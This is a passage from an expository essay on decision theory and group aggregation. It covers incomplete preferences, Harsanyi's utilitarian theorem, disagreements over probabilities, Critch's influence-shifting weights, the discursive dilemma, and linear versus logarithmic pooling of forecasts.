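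Their main argument is that she shouldn't mind which side of the coin gives her which career. They illustrate the idea with an apple, an orange and poison. An apple and an orange may be hard to compare, but both are better than poison in every way. Surely nobody minds whether heads gives the apple and tails the poison or the other way round, and the same goes for the orange and the poison. Now consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

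| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| **Second** | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| **Third** | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| **Fourth** | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping the poison with a fruit, so she should be indifferent between neighbors and, by transitivity, between the first and the fourth. These two have the same outcome in state 3. If we ignore that state, they differ only in which state gives the apple and which gives the orange, so she should be indifferent to swapping the fruits. By the same reasoning, she should be indifferent to swapping the careers in the gamble without a raise. After the swap, that gamble gives poet on heads and lawyer on tails, which is a dollar worse than the other gamble however the coin lands.

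The argument is good, but it assumes that when we compare two gambles, we should ignore states in which they have the same outcome. People violate this principle in Allais's example, and someone who thinks those people are reasonable can reject it here too. She need not be open to exploitation. A dealer could try to lead her from the raise to the gamble without a raise, and then to the same gamble with the careers swapped, which would cost her a dollar for certain. This is the same trick as with the egg and the album, and Thornley's rule would stop it at the second step.

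In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) found a conflict that doesn't depend on which side of the coin gives which prize. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She doesn't prefer gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles to keeping what she has, nor does she prefer gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, a coin flip decides which of these two trades she gets. On average she would gain one marble and one matchstick. But she prefers neither result to what she has, so it is hard to see why she should want to play.

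Independence nevertheless requires her to play, if she is neutral about risk when only one kind of item is at stake. Lederman's argument starts from a four-sided die that gives her four matchsticks, takes four matchsticks, gives her four marbles or takes four marbles. She should be indifferent to rolling it. Now improve the game by adding four marbles when she loses matchsticks and four matchsticks when she loses marbles:

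- **Results with four marbles gained:** she loses either four matchsticks or none, which is worth the same to her as losing two.
- **Results with four matchsticks gained:** she loses either four marbles or none, which is worth the same to her as losing two.

The improved game is therefore worth exactly as much to her as the Hard Game, and it is better than what she has.

A committee would find this easy. If one member collected only matchsticks and the other only marbles, both would expect to gain from the Hard Game and would vote for it. After the flip, one would want to undo the result, and the other would veto that. People often agree to gambles on these terms. Lederman thinks the explanation is much less appealing when the members are only two things that one person cares about, because a dimension of value has no interest in its own prospects. He develops a theory that gives up independence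 and lets Mira decline, though he isn't sure it is right.

Francis and Gustafsson think that she should play. They compare a job that offers $160,000 and 35 days of vacation with a coin flip between two other jobs, one offering $100,000 and 55 days and the other $200,000 and 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the first job against either of the others and still sensibly prefer it to the flip, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days. It seems that a preference between gambles doesn't always require a preference between their prizes, but the example is more convincing for someone who already evaluates each good by its average.

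### Do people have incomplete preferences?

Gaps in preferences are hard to observe because a person who has to choose will choose something. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found an indirect way to detect them. They showed 218 students in Toronto pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each shape, the students also stated how high a lottery's chance of winning had to be for them to prefer it to the bet. They could answer with a range, within which a coin toss would decide between the bet and the lottery. Finally, they could bet on either shape or set the odds for a random choice between the two.

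A range doesn't prove that there is a gap, because someone who can rank everything may still like to hedge. But a liking for hedging can't explain every range. Suppose a student gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. At 55%, she is willing to let a coin decide between the lottery and a bet on either shape. If she can rank everything and likes hedging, an even mix of the coin toss for the left shape and the one for the right should be at least as good to her as the 55% lottery. But exactly one of the bets wins, so the mix has only a 52.5% chance of winning, which is plainly worse than the lottery.

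In 53% of rounds, the students behaved like expected-utility maximizers with precise beliefs. They gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those (about a sixth of all rounds) their answers broke the limits of even a very general model of people who can rank every option and like hedging. Confusion doesn't seem to explain this, since students who did well on a quiz about the rules broke the limits in a similar way. Concluding that the students couldn't rank every option assumes that they treated each question separately, and they could have given the same answers if the model's other assumptions were wrong.

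A comparison between squares and rectangles makes gaps more plausible. The researchers used two squares and two rectangles with practically the same areas, and students picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for squares and 55% for rectangles. Yet they gave ranges in 32% of rounds with the squares and 54% with the rectangles. Half the answers for the squares were exactly 50% for both shapes, compared with 18% for the rectangles. Comparing rectangles requires weighing a difference in height against a difference in width, much like weighing salary against fulfillment.

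The answers also fit a model by the economist Truman Bewley, in which a person has a set of probabilities and prefers a bet only if it is better according to all of them. On this model, someone who gives the left shape a range of 40% to 70% should give the right shape 30% to 60%, so the four endpoints average 50%. In the rounds with ranges, just over half the averages fell between 49% and 51%. Halevy and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to test this model. Every student wanted the larger shape because it paid the same $30, so any committee behind these answers would have members who share one aim but disagree about the odds.

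## Must the parts' utilities simply be added up?

A committee with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation, but some groups need a definite ranking. A government has to choose between a hospital and a railway, and a couple who share a household robot have to decide what it does when they disagree. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group whose ranking satisfies the VNM axioms has little freedom in how it combines its members' aims.

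His theorem has four premises:

- Every member satisfies the VNM axioms and therefore has a utility function.
- The group satisfies them too.
- The members and the group agree on the probabilities in every lottery.
- The group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant that affects no choice:

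U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

These premises allow zero or negative weights, so a group could satisfy them even if it counted one member's gain as a loss. A stronger condition ensures positive weights by requiring the group to prefer one option to another whenever some member does and no member prefers the reverse. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi used the indifference condition in 1955 and suggested the stronger one in a footnote.

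### Straight lines on a graph

Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but economists have since found several correct proofs. A graph is enough to show the idea when there are two members.

We can plot every lottery as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. If two lotteries share a point, both members are indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's ranking can therefore depend only on the points. A fair coin toss between two lotteries gives the point halfway between theirs, and biased coins give the rest of the line segment joining them, so the set of feasible points is convex, meaning it has no dents.

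If the group is indifferent between two points, independence makes it indifferent between those points and any mixture of them. Its indifference curves are therefore straight lines, and independence also makes them parallel. Only a weighted sum of the two utilities has such lines and ranks lotteries by expected value. The group's favorite point is the last feasible point that one of these lines touches as it slides outward. The line's slope gives the ratio of the weights. If Alice has a weight of 2 and Bob a weight of 1, the group will take up to two units of utility from Bob to give one to Alice.

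Conversely, at any Pareto optimal point, some straight line touches the feasible set without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives weights for which the point is best. So if two people reach a Pareto optimal deal by haggling, the deal also maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, even if they never thought of adding them. If they haggle over each decision separately, they may end up with different weights each time, like the company whose departments trade apples and oranges at different rates. Both could then usually do better by using the same weights throughout.

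Real groups will not meet Harsanyi's conditions exactly, but this may not matter much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a group that only slightly violates the Pareto condition has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

### Where do the weights come from?

The theorem does not specify the weights, and choosing them is most of the difficulty for a group with conflicting aims. If the pizza committee gave the pepperoni member a weight of 0.6 and the mushroom member 0.4, it would always choose pepperoni over mushrooms, so the members would argue about the weights instead of the toppings.

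Equal weights alone don't solve the problem, because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten would make him count ten times as much. One convention sets the utility of each member's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, but this treats someone who mildly prefers one wallpaper to another the same as someone whose life is at stake.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for counting everyone equally, which *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. If she is rational, she will judge a situation by the average utility of the people in it. But to take that average, she must already be able to compare being Alice with being Bob. The argument also seems less natural for business partners than for a moral philosopher, since the partners know who they are.

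### Tossing a coin for a ticket

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected that a weighted sum places no value on giving people a fair chance. Suppose Alice and Bob want the same concert ticket equally, and the group considers it equally good for either to have it. Independence implies that tossing a coin for the ticket is just as good as handing it to Alice. Most people would prefer the toss, because it gives Bob a chance. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves lists Diamond among the critics who doubt that the axioms apply to an overall ranking, even if they are reasonable for individuals.

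Harsanyi's defenders can reply by describing the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is different from losing because the group favored Alice, and if Bob minds favoritism, his utility function already reflects that. But the reply fails if Alice and Bob care only about the ticket. In that case, a group that insists on tossing a coin values something that neither of them values.

A group that prefers tossing a coin also has to know when to stop. If Alice wins the toss, the group faces the same choice as before, between giving her the ticket and tossing the coin, and last time it preferred to toss. It can avoid repeating the toss by remembering that Bob has had his chance, much as the woman with the wedding album had to remember what she had turned down. Garrabrant, who rejects independence, thinks rational agents can hold themselves to agreements like accepting the result of a toss.

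The indifference condition is open to a different complaint about fairness. Suppose that there are now two tickets, and compare these lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Together** | Both get tickets | Neither does |
| **Apart** | Only Alice does | Only Bob does |

In both lotteries, each person has an even chance of a ticket, so if tickets are all they care about, the group has to be indifferent between the two. Someone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the first lottery, in which neither person ever does better than the other. As Greaves notes, such a person has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition when it applies to prospects rather than final outcomes.

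### Dividing a cake

Ngo thinks that weighted sums are too inflexible for coalitions. He imagines that Alice and Bob each have a utility proportional to the amount of cake they get. Suppose they have 100 cakes to divide. No weights make the group prefer an even split. If one person's weight is even slightly higher, the group gives that person all 100. If the weights are equal, every division is equally good, and a tiny bribe could shift all the cakes to one person.

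On the graph, the edge of the feasible set is a straight line here, so the group's line touches it either at one end or along its whole length. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide who gets everything. But an expected-utility maximizer never prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, and the loser would be tempted to back out.

But few people value the hundredth cake as much as the first. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, equal weights give them 50 each, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give them about 69 and 31. The edge of the feasible set is now curved, so a small change in the weights produces a small change in the division.

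Differences in how much flour a cake takes can also help, even if utilities are proportional to cake. Suppose a day's flour makes 11 cakes for one person or 10 for the other, depending on whose oven is working better, and each has the better oven half the time. If they halve the flour every day, each averages 5.25 cakes. If all of it goes to the person with the better oven, each averages 5.5. Someone who cares only about the expected number of cakes should prefer giving it all to the better oven, although this leaves one person with nothing every day. And if each extra cake for the same person takes steadily more flour, the best plan serves both of them each day.

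These replies seem right about cake, but diminishing returns don't apply to chances of winning Diamond's ticket. Expected utility is always proportional to the probability of winning, so a chance of a ticket works like cake in Ngo's example. A group that wants to share out chances as well as goods must either value fairness as part of the outcome or give up independence. Ngo also objects that the replies assume idealized bargaining. Alice and Bob would have to report their own utilities, and each could gain by exaggerating.

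### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that VNM utilities represent choices between lotteries and need not measure welfare.

Suppose Alice's welfare is proportional to the number of cakes she gets, but she is cautious, and is indifferent between 25 cakes for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. Her choice fits a utility equal to the square root of the number of cakes, since 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. If Bob is the same, a group that adds up these utilities with equal weights will insist on an even split, while a group that adds up their welfare will not care how the cakes are divided.

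Greaves replies that this objection assumes a scale of welfare that exists independently of such choices, on which 100 cakes could be exactly four times as good for Alice as 25. In her view, words such as "well-being" had no single precise scale before decision theory, and Harsanyi was entitled to give them one. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her reply covers only the scale within one person's life, and she treats comparisons between people as a separate issue.

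The objection matters less for a coalition than for a moral theory. Two companies in a joint venture want to choose consistently and don't need the total to measure anyone's happiness.

### When members disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's assumption of shared probabilities is harder to defend. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that most people want peace and prosperity but disagree about what would produce them.

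Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that there is no generally satisfactory way to combine members' beliefs into one set of probabilities, combine their utilities into one utility function, and maximize the group's expected utility. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. The group also had to accept any belief that all its members share, and its decisions had to be Pareto optimal. The only procedures that meet all these conditions let one member dictate the group's beliefs.

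*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) summarizes a similar theorem, which Mongin published in 1995, about groups that satisfy Savage's axioms. If the members' beliefs and tastes differ enough, a group that follows every unanimous preference must copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If the group must also follow unanimous indifference and side with any member whose preference no one opposes, no ranking satisfies all the conditions.

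Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler illustrate the problem with a duel between two gentlemen, who may fight or back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to dying, and each is 85% sure he would win. Each therefore expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel and prefers it to backing down.

If the group averages the two men's utilities with equal weights, it will reject the duel even though both of them want to fight. Whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other −5, for an average of −2, so the group's beliefs about their marksmanship make no difference. If the weights are unequal and the group's probability of each result is a weighted average of the two men's probabilities, the group will favor the duel only if the same man has more than 97% of the weight on both beliefs and utilities.

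The problem remains when members have gaps in their preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) finds rules for combining such members when the probabilities are given, but *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves another impossibility when they are not. Even if all the members have the same set of probabilities, a counterpart of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting their tastes.

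### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin blames the Pareto principle. He calls an agreement like the duelists' spurious unanimity, because their disagreements about values and about facts happen to cancel out. In another of his examples, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some think their way of life is backward and want the bridge because they expect it to end that way of life. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an international organization no reason to pay for the bridge, since they want it for opposite reasons.

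Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore restrict the Pareto condition to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and, more surprisingly, that the group's probabilities are a weighted combination of the members'.

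The proof starts with events that every member considers 50% likely. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if such an event happens and winning it if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so it must give the event a probability of 50%. The proof uses this to derive the weights on beliefs, which add up to one and need not match the weights on utilities.

Agreement about probabilities can be misleading too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) warns that members may agree only because they have different private information. In Mongin's example, 1% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing each other's. Both then say that there is a 1% chance that the number of white balls drawn was even. Anyone who hears both answers can work out that each person drew a white ball, so the number was two, which is even.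 Yet any average of their probabilities would still be 1%. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) uses a variant of the duel to show that averaging beliefs can also conflict with Bayesian updating.

A later proposal keeps more of the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for every member. A trade of apples for oranges passes this test if the traders have different tastes. The duel fails it because each man would need a better than 83% chance of winning, which they can't both have.

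These restrictions are easier to accept for an outside planner than for the members themselves. The planner has good reason to suspect that somebody is wrong. But each duelist has considered the other's confidence and still expects to gain. If their coalition forbids the duel, it denies them something both prefer, and they may prefer to leave.

### Weights that follow the forecasts

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the full Pareto condition and gives up the separation between beliefs and values. In his setting, two parties build a machine to act for them. They have different beliefs, and each knows the other's beliefs but isn't persuaded by them. Before the machine observes anything, they choose a policy that specifies what it will do after every possible series of observations. They want the policy to be Pareto optimal when each party judges it by its own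 beliefs.

Because the parties can choose between policies by tossing a coin, the feasible set on the graph is still convex. At any Pareto optimal policy, a straight line touches the set without cutting through it, so the policy maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights w₁ and w₂. E₁ and E₂ are expectations under the first and second party's beliefs.

Each expectation is a sum over the things that the machine might observe. After it has observed o, only the part of the sum that involves o still matters:

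w₁P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o]

The machine now multiplies each party's original weight by the probability that the party gave to o. It therefore gives more weight to the utility function of whichever party predicted better.

Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and the first gives rain a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.1. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to one, these are 0.9 and 0.1. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.01. If the second day is dry instead, they return to 0.5 each.

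The weights follow the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, but they measure influence. One can also read them as probabilities in a fictional world where a hidden coin has decided which party is right about both the facts and what is good. Critch admits that this is unnatural, but suggests that if a person's mind followed such a policy, the shifts in weight might feel like discovering an answer to a moral question.

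If the parties have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Even a policy that serves only the first party is Pareto optimal.

Changing the weights can make both parties better off by their own beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

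No fixed weights achieve this. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake regardless of its color. Between 1/3 and 2/3 the robot splits the cake, and above 2/3 Alice gets it all. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot can choose between two of these divisions, but one party still expects no more than 20.

This is also the sort of agreement that Mongin distrusts. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the real odds of a red cake, while splitting would have produced 40. No single probability could make both Alice and Bob prefer the bet, since each would need more than a 2/3 chance of winning. They both prefer it only because their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 180%.

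### Is it fair to lose all influence?

If Bob's forecasts keep failing, his weight approaches zero. If he gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, he loses all his influence at once, and no later success can restore it. The machine then gives his values no weight, even though his mistake was about facts. Each party also has only one weight, so someone who is bad at forecasting rain loses influence over school meals too.

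The best defense is that he agreed to it because he expected to gain. Alice and Bob could have protected him by agreeing that neither weight could fall below 0.4, but then their robot would always have split the cake, and both would have expected 20 instead of 27. Guaranteed influence also gives people less reason to forecast carefully. Someone who loses influence need not lose everything. If each person's utility were the logarithm of their share of the cake, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would leave the loser with a tenth of it.

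This defense depends on what Bob knew. Critch assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. If Alice has seen the cake and Bob hasn't, he should want to learn from her before he bets. Critch suggests people might trade influence for information, but leaves the method to future work. The defense is also weaker when applied to a part of a mind or a future generation that never agreed to the terms.

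Even well-informed members might not choose these bets selfishly. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* points out that influence usually matters only at certain tipping points. In the cake example, Alice should be indifferent to a change in her weight from 0.4 to 0.6, but she should care a lot about crossing 2/3. A selfish bettor would take these thresholds into account, while the weights in Critch's theorem change in the same simple way whether or not a threshold is near. The rule therefore makes more sense as part of a Pareto-optimal joint plan than as a series of bets that each member would make alone.

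Bob was happy to bet when he expected 27, but once the cake turns out to be red, he gets nothing from the joint plan and has no selfish reason to keep to it. Critch and Russell therefore expect such contracts to help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. If Bob can still walk away or cause trouble, Alice may do better to leave him some of the cake.

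## How can many sets of beliefs be combined into one?

Critch's machine can serve two parties without deciding which of them is right about the facts. But many groups have to settle on one answer. A court has to decide whether there was a contract, and a weather service has to publish one forecast even if its meteorologists disagree.

Combining beliefs is hard even when each one is just a yes or no. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe three judges hearing a breach-of-contract claim. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

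| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge 2** | No | Yes | No |
| **Judge 3** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority finds that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group can't always follow the majority of its members on every question and still hold consistent views.

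In another of their examples, the conflict is even sharper. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different condition, so all three vote against the guard, even though two of the three accept each condition.

### An impossibility theorem

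List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose two or more people judge at least two unrelated propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person accepts every proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the rest. No rule can guarantee that the group's judgments are equally rational while meeting three conditions:

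- **Universal domain.** The rule works for any combination of rational judgments that the members might hold.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which view.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The three-judge example shows why. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "the defendant broke it". P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so under anonymity and systematicity the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court accepts none, it must accept "P and Q", since it has to accept either that or its negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which the court did not accept.

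A larger odd-numbered group has the same problem if the extra members come in pairs, with one accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. In an even-numbered group, half the members might accept "P and Q" and the other half might accept its negation, so the group would have to accept both statements or neither.

### Ways out

Systematicity is the easiest condition to give up, and legal doctrine provides a way to do it. The judges could vote only on the contract and the breach, then derive the verdict from the results, which would make the defendant liable. This gives the court a consistent set of reasons. But under the same method, the employees would buy a guard that none of them wants, and people don't always agree on which propositions are the premises. The method also rewards insincere voting. Judge 1 thinks the defendant should go free, and can bring this about by voting that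 there was no valid contract, despite believing there was one.

If the judges vote only on liability, they find the defendant not liable. The court then can't explain its verdict, because on each condition for liability, a majority thinks he met it.

A group can also revise its earlier views. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. If a majority opposes cuts to other spending in September, the party may have to overrule that majority or go back on something it has announced. Their 2011 book *Group Agency* describes a procedure for such cases. Members vote on one question at a time, and whenever a result conflicts with earlier ones, they discuss which to give up. The outcome may depend on the order of the questions.

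Finally, the group can leave some questions open. If there are k questions and the group accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept, it will never contradict itself. With three questions, the court would need more than two thirds of its judges to agree on each, so here it would reach no finding on any of them. Such gaps are acceptable for the pizza committee but usually not for a court.

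### Does the court have beliefs of its own?

*Group Agency* claims that a group which keeps its views consistent in one of these ways can itself be a rational agent. The group's beliefs still depend on its members' attitudes and its procedures, but the members' views on a question don't always settle the group's view on that question. For example, if two courts decide liability by voting on the premises, their judges can split identically on liability but differently on the premises, and the courts can then reach opposite verdicts. Working out what follows from a court's past rulings may therefore predict its next ruling better than polling the judges on the result.

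A serious objection is that the members do all the reasoning. Some judge has to notice the contradiction, and the judges decide what to do about it. Anyone who knows their views, their aims and the voting rule can predict the verdict without attributing beliefs to the court, and may predict it better. If Judge 1 votes insincerely, the court will record that there was no contract, though two of its three judges think there was. We can explain this ruling by Judge 1's aim but not by the court's past rulings.

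The objection is strong for three judges whom an observer knows well. It is weaker for a large company, where nobody knows what all the employees think and the company's published commitments may be the best guide to what it will do. But this reply defends group beliefs only as a useful way to predict behavior, and List and Pettit want to show more than that.

### Two ways to pool probabilities

The judges' contradiction disappears if the court can hold degrees of belief. Suppose each judge is certain of his views and the court averages the judges' probabilities. It then gives a probability of 2/3 to a valid contract, 2/3 to a breach and 1/3 to liability. These numbers are consistent, and averaging treats all judges and all propositions alike. The contradiction returns only if the court accepts every proposition with a probability above one half.

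Averaging probabilities is known as linear pooling. Its main rival is logarithmic pooling, which Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use to model subagents within a network. If member i gives outcome o the probability Pᵢ(o) and has weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to one, the two rules are:

- **Linear:** P(o) = Σᵢ βᵢPᵢ(o)
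- **Logarithmic:** P(o) = (1/Z) Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

Z is the sum of the products over all outcomes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9, Bob gives it 0.5, and they have equal weights. The linear pool gives rain 0.70. The logarithmic pool starts with the geometric mean for each outcome, which is √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for rain and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for dry weather. Dividing each by their sum, 0.894, gives 0.75 and 0.25. The calculation is quicker with odds. Alice's are 9 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 1, so the geometric mean is 3 to 1, or 0.75 again. For this reason, forecasters often call the rule the geometric mean of odds.

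### Merging outcomes and learning from evidence

Linear pooling gives the same answer however finely the group divides up the outcomes, but logarithmic pooling doesn't. Suppose Alice and Bob now distinguish rain from snow:

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Bob** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Linear pool** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Logarithmic pool** | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

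Both think there is a 50% chance of dry weather, but the logarithmic pool raises it to 56% because they disagree about how likely rain and snow are. If they had merged rain and snow into "wet" before pooling, the pool would have given dry weather a 50% chance.

Taking the geometric mean of odds for each outcome separately can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, one of which must occur. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The method gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%.

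Logarithmic pooling does better when new evidence arrives. In the earlier example, Alice's forecast for rain was 0.9 and Bob's was 0.5. If a barometer then gives a reading that both agree is nine times as likely on a dry day as on a rainy one, Bayes' rule divides each person's odds of rain by nine. Alice's odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5, and Bob's fall from 1:1 to 1:9, a probability of 0.1.

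- **Linear pooling:** if they update and then pool, they get 0.30. If they pool first, the group's 0.70 falls to 0.21.
- **Logarithmic pooling:** they get 0.25 in either order, because updating multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

A trader could profit from the difference. Before the reading, a group that pools linearly would charge him 21 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, with a refund if the barometer shows anything else. After the reading, it would buy the bet back for 30 cents. He gains 9 cents if the reading appears and loses nothing if it doesn't.

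The group can prevent this by also updating its weights, as Critch's machine does. Bob thought a dry day was more likely than Alice did, so he gave the reading a higher probability. His weight rises to 0.74 and Alice's falls to 0.26, and the pool of their new beliefs is 0.21, the correct value. A betting market can produce the same shifts by moving money between traders. A group that pools linearly therefore can't both keep its members' influence fixed and learn consistently.

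Logarithmic pooling has a different drawback. If any member with positive weight gives an outcome a probability of zero, the group does too, however confident the others are. Very small probabilities also have a large effect. If Alice gives an event 10% and Bob gives it 1 in 1,000, the logarithmic pool is about 1%. If Bob says 1 in 10,000 instead, it falls to 0.33%, while the linear pool stays at about 5%. This sensitivity is useful if Bob has good reason for the lower number, but harmful if he is careless. The three judges couldn't use logarithmic pooling at all, because each is certain that the others are wrong, so every possibility would get a probability of zero.

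### Each rule as the closest compromise

Both rules find the distribution that is closest to the members' beliefs, but they measure closeness in opposite directions. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σₒ P(o) ln(P(o)/Q(o))

Suppose a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. D(P‖Q) is then the extra penalty she should expect for reporting Q when the true probabilities are P. It is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise.

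First, suppose the group chooses P to minimize Σᵢ βᵢD(Pᵢ‖P), which is the average cost of using the group's forecast if each member in turn is right. Writing L for the linear pool, the only part of this sum that depends on P is

−Σₒ L(o) ln P(o).

This is the penalty that someone who believes L expects from reporting P. It is smallest when she reports what she believes (P = L).

Now suppose the group instead minimizes Σᵢ βᵢD(P‖Pᵢ), the average cost of using a member's forecast if the group is right. This equals

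Σₒ P(o)[ln P(o) − Σᵢ βᵢ ln Pᵢ(o)].

If G denotes the logarithmic pool, then by definition Σᵢ βᵢ ln Pᵢ(o) = ln G(o) + ln Z. The whole expression therefore equals D(P‖G) − ln Z, which is smallest when P = G.

The direction explains the veto. The second sum is infinite if the group gives any probability to something a member has ruled out, whereas the first is infinite if the group rules out something a member considers possible.

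Each rule also guarantees an improvement under one way of scoring forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If it rains, Alice's 0.9 scores 0.01 and Bob's 0.5 scores 0.25, for an average of 0.13, while their linear pool of 0.7 scores 0.09. If it stays dry, their average is 0.53 and the pool scores 0.49, which is again better by 0.04.

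With the logarithmic penalty, the logarithmic pool beats the members' average penalty by a fixed amount, here about 0.11. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the same reasoning doesn't guarantee that averaging log odds will improve the Brier score. Neither rule is guaranteed to beat the best member.

### Forecasts that are too timid

Both rules can waste information. Suppose Alice and Bob each start at 50%, read separate instruments and arrive at 80%. Either rule combines their probabilities into 80%. But each reading has raised the odds from even to 4 to 1, so someone who saw both readings, and knew that their errors were independent, would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If Alice and Bob had read the same instrument, 80% would be right. Someone given only their probabilities can't tell which case applies.

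A common remedy, called extremizing, is to raise the pooled odds to a power d above 1, which pushes the forecast toward 0 or 1. In this example, d = 2 gives exactly the right answer. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, showed that no rule can guarantee much without limits on how the experts' information overlaps. Guarantees are possible if, roughly, each expert's information adds less the more one already knows. They propose a power of √3, or about 1.73, which would turn a pooled 75% into 87%.

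The best-known evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, pooled forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts. Their method takes the geometric mean of the odds and extremizes it by raising it to a power estimated from the data. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, this method had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and the ordinary logarithmic pool, although the forecasts didn't follow the distribution it assumes.

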